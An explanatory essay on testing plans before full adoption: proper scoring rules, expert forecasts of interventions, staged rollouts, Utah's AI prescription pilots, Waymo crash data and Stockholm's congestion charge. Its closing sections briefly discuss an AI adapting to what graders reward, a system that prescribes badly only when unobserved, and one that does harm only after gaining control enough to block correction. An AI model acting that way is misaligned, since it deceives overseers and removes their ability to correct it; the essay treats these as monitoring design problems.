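A scoring rule that encourages honest weather forecasts can encourage dishonest forecasts about a plan, because the forecast can affect which plan is chosen and therefore which forecast is scored. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's current forecast gives solar a two-in-three chance of profit and wind a two-in-five chance. An expert agrees about wind but knows solar's chance is only one in three. She forecasts last and is paid according to how much her forecast improves on the previous one under a proper scoring rule.

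If she is honest, the company chooses wind. She earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the forecast for wind and nobody will see how solar would have done. If she instead says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment. Her correction to the solar forecast now counts, so she expects to earn 2/9 of a point by misleading the company.

According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Othman and Sandholm proved a general version of this problem in 2010. If a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule can make complete honesty the only best policy. Chen and colleagues found that to restore this incentive for honesty, the decision-maker must give every option some chance of being chosen, including those that look worse, and then divide the score by the chance that the chosen option had.

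Suppose the company follows the forecasts 90% of the time and takes the other option 10% of the time. If the expert is honest, the company has a 10% chance of choosing solar, but her score for it is ten times as large, so she still expects 2/9. If she lies about wind, the company has a 90% chance of choosing solar, but her score for it is divided by 0.9, so she again expects 2/9. The lie no longer gains her anything on solar, and her false forecast for wind now loses her 8/25 of a point on average. Overall, she expects to lose about a tenth of a point.

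To get this honesty, the company has to take the option it believes is worse one time in ten. It could reduce that to one time in a hundred, but a score might then be multiplied by 100, so the expert's pay would depend heavily on luck. A council using this method would sometimes have to reject a plan it had good reason to adopt, or adopt one it thought harmful. Few voters would accept that, though a council that did it often enough would in effect be running a randomised trial.

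Chen and colleagues also describe an alternative without any gamble, in which a single expert recommends an option and earns more if it turns out well. An AI developer could use a similar reward in training. But this reward doesn't support honesty about everything the council wants to know. As *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* reports, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that when advice determines the decision, such rewards can make the adviser truthful only about the expected value of the recommended option. The adviser has no comparable reason to be honest about options that nobody will try, such as the bus lanes in the claim "The charge will help more than bus lanes would."

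### Predicting what an intervention will do

When researchers run a randomised trial, they can score forecasts of its effects. The results are mixed even for experts.

In a study published in *Nature* in 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes to encourage exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists had worked on the designs and presumably expected them to work. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits while they ran, by between 9% and 27%, and only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards. Outside judges, including professors of public health and professionals in applied behavioural science, were also asked to forecast the results, but they failed to predict which programmes would do best.

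In a 2022 study, Milkman and colleagues sent 22 different sets of text messages to nearly 700,000 pharmacy customers to encourage flu vaccination. The most successful messages told people that a flu shot was waiting for them. Neither experts nor members of the public had expected those messages to work best.

Picking the winner is a hard test, since many of the programmes were similar and some of the differences between them were due to luck. Experts did better in a 2018 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, who asked 208 academics how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 incentives. Their average forecast was fairly close to the results, and closer than nearly all the individual forecasts. As a group, the experts beat non-experts at predicting the size of the effects, but not at ranking the incentives.

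Forecasters who have studied other cities may be able to tell the council roughly how far a £5 charge would cut traffic. Judging whether £5 or £7 would be better for the shops is more like choosing between two versions of a text message, a task at which experts have a poor record.

Language models may share this weakness, since the GPT-4 simulations by Hewitt and colleagues also did worse on studies that compared many interventions. The researchers could check the forecasts in all of these studies because somebody had run the experiments on hundreds or thousands of people. A good record on such experiments is some reason to take a model's forecast for the charge seriously, but we can't tell from one city's results whether the model forecast the effect correctly.

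## Can a staged rollout stand in for a full test?

The council could also find out what a charge does by trying it on one bridge, or for a few months, and extending it only if that goes well. In a staged rollout like this, the plan grows in steps, and the council decides after each one whether to continue. Each step produces ground truth, which no simulation or forecast can provide, but only about a small or short version of the plan.

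The first step should be small enough that the council can recover from a failure. It also needs a comparison group, such as similar streets or weeks without the charge, because nobody can rerun the year to see what would have happened otherwise. Before starting, the council should write down which results would make it stop, and it should expand only if it doesn't see them.

Without a rule fixed in advance, the council could explain away a bad result or keep looking until it found a good one. Suppose the charge has no effect on bus speeds, and the council tests the growing data ten times at the usual 5% level. The chance that at least one test shows a "significant" effect is about 19%, as the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969. Medical trials usually set stricter thresholds for early tests to address this problem.

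### Testing the reason or watching for trouble

Suppose the council divides half a year into pairs of weeks and tosses a coin to decide which week in each pair gets the charge. Bad weather and roadworks are then as likely to fall in free weeks as in charged ones. If buses average 8 miles an hour, with a standard deviation of 0.3 from week to week, the difference between 13 charged and 13 free weeks has a standard error of about 0.12. A gain of 5%, or 0.4 miles an hour, would be easy to detect.

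This tests the claim that the charge makes buses faster. If the council also wants to run extra buses, it can toss a second coin to decide which weeks they run, which separates their effect from the charge's. But drivers may save their trips for free weeks, which exaggerates the effect, and they won't sell their cars over a charge that applies only in some weeks, which understates it. The design can't test the claim about shops, because customers who stay away one week may come the next.

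Many rollouts have no comparison group. The organisers give a product to a few people, watch for anything bad, and then give it to more. They will notice obvious harm, such as a crash or an allergic reaction. But the extra deaths in the trial of heart drugs looked like deaths from heart disease, so researchers could detect them only by comparison with the placebo group.

### What a clean record proves

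Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions, which the company Nolla Health announced in October 2026, is mostly a way to monitor for problems. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system writes a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a first prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages. The table's last column shows what the organisers could conclude if nothing went wrong.

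| Stage | What physicians do | Highest failure rate consistent with a spotless record |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two approve each prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | About 0.6% |
| Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every side effect or escalated case | Depends on the number reviewed |

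These limits come from a short calculation. If each prescription independently has a probability p of being a failure, the chance of n prescriptions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't show that.

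If a failure means a prescription that a physician would reject, all 500 cases count. If it means serious harm to a patient, the first 100 provide little evidence about the system alone, because physicians could stop a dangerous prescription before anyone used it. That leaves 400 cases and a limit of about 0.75%. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 67% chance of getting through those 400 cases without an incident.

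To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Even if the system matched the physicians in 95 of the first 100 cases, its long-run rate of disagreement could still be about one in ten, by the same 5% standard. Agreement is also an indirect measure of accuracy, since physicians and the system could make the same mistake.

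These rates may be acceptable for acne, which the company calls low risk, but they would not be for a drug that can kill. The stages also don't test the company's reason for the service, that it will close a gap in access to care. Acne comes and goes, so a patient whose skin clears after two months might have improved anyway. The company could test its reason by giving a random half of applicants the app immediately and the rest the app three months later, then comparing how many in each group had received treatment and how clear their skin was.

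Whether a rollout's record looks clean also depends on who assesses it. Since January 2026 another company, Doctronic, has used AI to renew existing prescriptions in Utah. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays data from local journalists that patients made 2,317 requests by September and the AI completed fewer than 600. The company reported no adverse events, but for 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI about safety. Both reports can be true because an unsafe renewal does not always cause harm, but the physicians' reviews give an earlier warning.

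The system may be unable to detect some harms. Several medicines on Doctronic's list require blood tests for safe use, but researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public documents showing that the system receives laboratory results. They point out that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

The Doctronic pilot also raises the question of who can stop a rollout. In an April letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board may have been wrong, but the requests counted up to September show that the pilot continued despite its objection.

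In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce tells applicants to set out in advance their benchmarks for moving to the next phase and a procedure for moving back if results get worse. However, Nolla's contract, the department's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lets the parties change the safety protocol midway if they all sign. Such a change is sensible if they learn of a new danger, but they could also relax a target the system had failed to meet.

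### Three hundred lifetimes of driving

Road deaths are so rare per mile that it takes a very long clean record to show that a car is safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

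A single death during testing raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the cars would need about 435 million miles. Showing that they are safer than human drivers takes even more driving than showing that they are no worse. If driverless cars really had 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended pilot programs and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

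Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reported a 95% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death, and an 82% reduction in all injury crashes.

At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over 270 million miles. So even with no deaths, the largest driverless record would only just meet the 2016 standard, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. But crashes in this combined category are common enough to be informative. Over the 220.6 million miles to March 2026, human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes, while Waymo had about three, a difference too large for luck to plausibly explain.

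Passengers choose when and where to ride, so the comparison is not random. Waymo adjusts for this by giving more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it leaves motorways out of the human figures. It lacks the data to adjust for the time of day, which also affects the risk. The human figure for injury crashes includes the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. These choices could change the result somewhat, but it is hard to see how they could eliminate a twentyfold difference.

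The data also provide some evidence about why the cars are safer. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than would be expected at the human rate, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. We would expect roughly this pattern if the gain comes from better driving, since a careful driver can avoid pulling out in front of someone but can do less about being hit from behind. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, and it doesn't show which part of the system is responsible for the gain.

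The formula treats all the miles as trials of the same thing, but a company changes its software all the time, so some of those miles were driven on versions that no longer exist. Counting only the current version's miles would make the record much shorter, but counting them all means assuming that no update has introduced a new fault.

### Stockholm switched its charge on and off

Stockholm tested congestion charging on its whole inner city from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they crossed the boundary on a weekday, up to 60 kronor a day. In a September referendum, a majority of voters in the city supported keeping the charge, and it returned permanently in August 2007.

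The transport researcher Jonas Eliasson and colleagues reported in 2009 that about 22% fewer vehicles crossed the boundary than in the same months of 2005, compared with an official target of 10% to 15%. They also found that queuing time on the main roads into the city fell by about a third in the morning rush hour and by about half in the afternoon.

In 2013, Eliasson and colleagues compared the results with the forecasts. The traffic model had predicted the fall in traffic, the shift to public transport and the effect on roads around the city well enough for planners to draw the right conclusions, and much better than experts' unaided judgment. But it had badly underestimated how much queues would ease. It calculated the delay on each road from that road's own traffic, so it couldn't simulate a queue at one junction spilling back and blocking the junction before it. Removing a modest number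 of cars therefore helped far more in the real city than in the simulated one. Some of the researchers had worked on the scheme, so they were partly judging their own work, but they report this failure plainly.

The trial had no identical city without the charge to compare Stockholm with, but its timing partly made up for this. Traffic fell when the charge began, rose when it ended, and fell again when it returned the following year. A recession or a change in petrol prices would be unlikely to produce changes at those same times. Traffic stayed slightly below its old level during the months without the charge, perhaps because some drivers had formed new habits, so those months were not a perfect comparison.

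The city had also bought nearly 200 new buses, which could have caused the fall in traffic. But the buses started running in August 2005, more than four months before the charge, and car traffic hardly changed until drivers had to pay. Starting the buses first gave the council a rough test of which measure mattered, at almost no cost.

So Stockholm's results confirmed the first of the AI system's three reasons, that fewer cars would enter, and showed that the charge caused most of the drop. Results from New York's toll are similar. According to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the toll, about 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year.

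The reason about buses has weaker support. Traffic as a whole moved faster in both cities, and Cook and colleagues estimate that it sped up by 11% inside New York's zone. But buses spend much of their time at stops, and the authority has reported much smaller gains for them than for cars. A councillor should therefore not expect buses to speed up as much as traffic overall.

Daunfeldt, Rudholm and Rämme examined the takings of 20 shopping centres and a sample of Stockholm's high-street shops in 2009 and found no harm from the trial. Cook and colleagues also found little effect on spending in New York. This is good evidence that shops don't lose many customers right away. But Stockholm's trial lasted only seven months, and a shop that is slowly losing trade can survive much longer than that.

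### Results that arrive too late

The council would have to wait five years to find out whether shops will still be open then. It could instead use a surrogate outcome, such as card spending after six months. A single early measurement may be misleading, so the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed in 2019 combining several into a "surrogate index".

Let Y be the late result, such as whether a shop survives for five years, and let S be a set of early measurements, such as spending and the number of customers. From older records, a researcher works out the average late result for each pattern of early ones, written h(S) = E[Y | S]. She then runs an experiment just long enough to observe S, and estimates the effect on Y as

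average h(S) with the charge − average h(S) without it

Suppose past records show that 90% of shops where spending held up over six months were still open five years later, compared with 70% of shops where it fell sharply. In a trial, spending falls sharply at 20% of the shops with the charge and 10% of the shops without it. The index is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86% with the charge and 88% without it, so the charge is expected to close about two more shops in every 100.

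The method worked well on a job-training experiment in California that had nine years of data. Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than when they used the long-term data.

But the index relies on a strong assumption that, once the early measurements are known, the treatment makes no further difference to the late result. In the example, two shops with the same spending after six months must be equally likely to survive whether or not there is a charge. If landlords expect the charge to hurt trade and stop renovating, shops inside the zone may close more often than their early sales suggest. If that lowered survival by another five points, the true effect would be −7, but the index would still give −2. The heart drugs broke the same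 assumption, because they affected patients' survival in a way that the extra heartbeats did not capture.

The link between early and late results must also be the same in the trial as in the older records, which is doubtful if online shopping has grown since then. Athey and colleagues suggest checking an index against later results as they come in, for example by predicting the second year from the first few months. Failing this check is a good reason to distrust the five-year figure, but passing it is weaker evidence that the figure is right, since a landlord's decision may take four years to affect the results.

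### Where small trials mislead

Some effects appear only at full scale. In the 1980s Tennessee randomly assigned over 11,000 young pupils to smaller or ordinary classes, and the pupils in small classes learned more. That experiment was too small to cause a shortage of teachers. But when California paid schools across the state to shrink their classes from 1996, the schools needed thousands of extra teachers, and many of those they hired had little experience. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found in 2009 that smaller classes helped in California, but that inexperienced teachers cancelled part of the gain.

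If a trial charges drivers on only one bridge, they can switch to the next one. The charge then looks very effective at removing cars from the first bridge and quite harmful to the roads around the second. Neither result would carry over to a charge on every bridge.

One remedy is to randomise the scale as well as the treatment. In France, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a programme that helped young graduates find work in 235 local areas. They randomly chose what share of eligible job-seekers in each area would be offered help, from none to all. They reported in 2013 that people who received help did better, but partly at the expense of those who did not, because they were competing for the same jobs. An ordinary trial comparing the two groups within each area would have made the programme look like a success. The method requires many separate areas, however, which a council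 with one city does not have. Stockholm avoided the problem by trying the whole scheme at once, because it could switch the charge off again.

Not every plan can be reversed. A shop that closes may not reopen, and a council that sells its car parks after a good first year can't easily get them back. The usual advice is to take the reversible steps first and keep the old arrangement going for as long as possible. The council could run the charge for two years before selling anything. This fails when the benefit comes only with the irreversible step, as with a tunnel that can't carry traffic until it is finished. It can also fail gradually, when people make long-term decisions because each stage has succeeded. If patients came to rely on AI for all their prescriptions and clinics closed, the state could still end the pilot, but there would be fewer doctors to go back to.

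A clean record is least helpful when the danger is a rare disaster. Suppose each use of a system gains one unit of benefit, and a disaster would lose 1,000 units. After 1,000 uses without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the chance of disaster per use is still 0.3%. At that rate, the expected loss would be 3 units for every unit gained. It takes 3,000 clean uses to bring the limit down to the break-even rate of 0.1%, or 3 million if the disaster is a thousand times worse.

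Engineers therefore count near misses and smaller failures too, just as the driving data include injuries. A driver who rarely injures anyone probably rarely kills anyone. These counts are another surrogate, and they need the same kind of assumption, that the system has no separate way of causing the worst outcome. Failures may also be linked. A tired driver has one crash, but a faulty update can reach every car in a fleet on the same night, and the miles driven before the update don't test it. Similarly, a lender can make thousands of good loans while house prices are rising, then see a large share fail together when prices drop. The formula treats each loan as a separate trial, but the loans all depended on house prices.

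The last difficulty is that behaviour can change with the stakes. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust while they ran. American regulators announced in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

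People also behave differently during a trial without intending to deceive. A driver who knows that a charge will end in July may put up with it and keep the car, and a shopkeeper may accept a bad half-year. The trial then produces less change than a permanent charge would. An AI system in a pilot may also respond to what its reviewers reward. The versions of OpenAI's o3 that Højmark and colleagues trained did this when their graders' preferences changed.

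The natural reply is to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary use. Utah's monthly sample comes close, provided that nothing in a case reveals whether a physician will review it. A system that prescribed badly only when unobserved would then be unable to tell which cases were safe from review, and physicians would eventually catch it if bad prescriptions were common enough. If 1% of prescriptions were bad, a physician who reviewed 100 in a month would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If one in 1,000 were bad, the chance would be about 10%.

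Random checks during a pilot give little evidence of what an AI would do with access it doesn't yet have. An AI that only prescribes acne treatment, for example, can't order large amounts of a dangerous drug or change a hospital's records. The organisers can grant such access in small steps and keep checking at each one, which works as long as early misconduct is visible and limited in its effects. It fails if the system first does harm after gaining enough control to stop anyone from correcting it.
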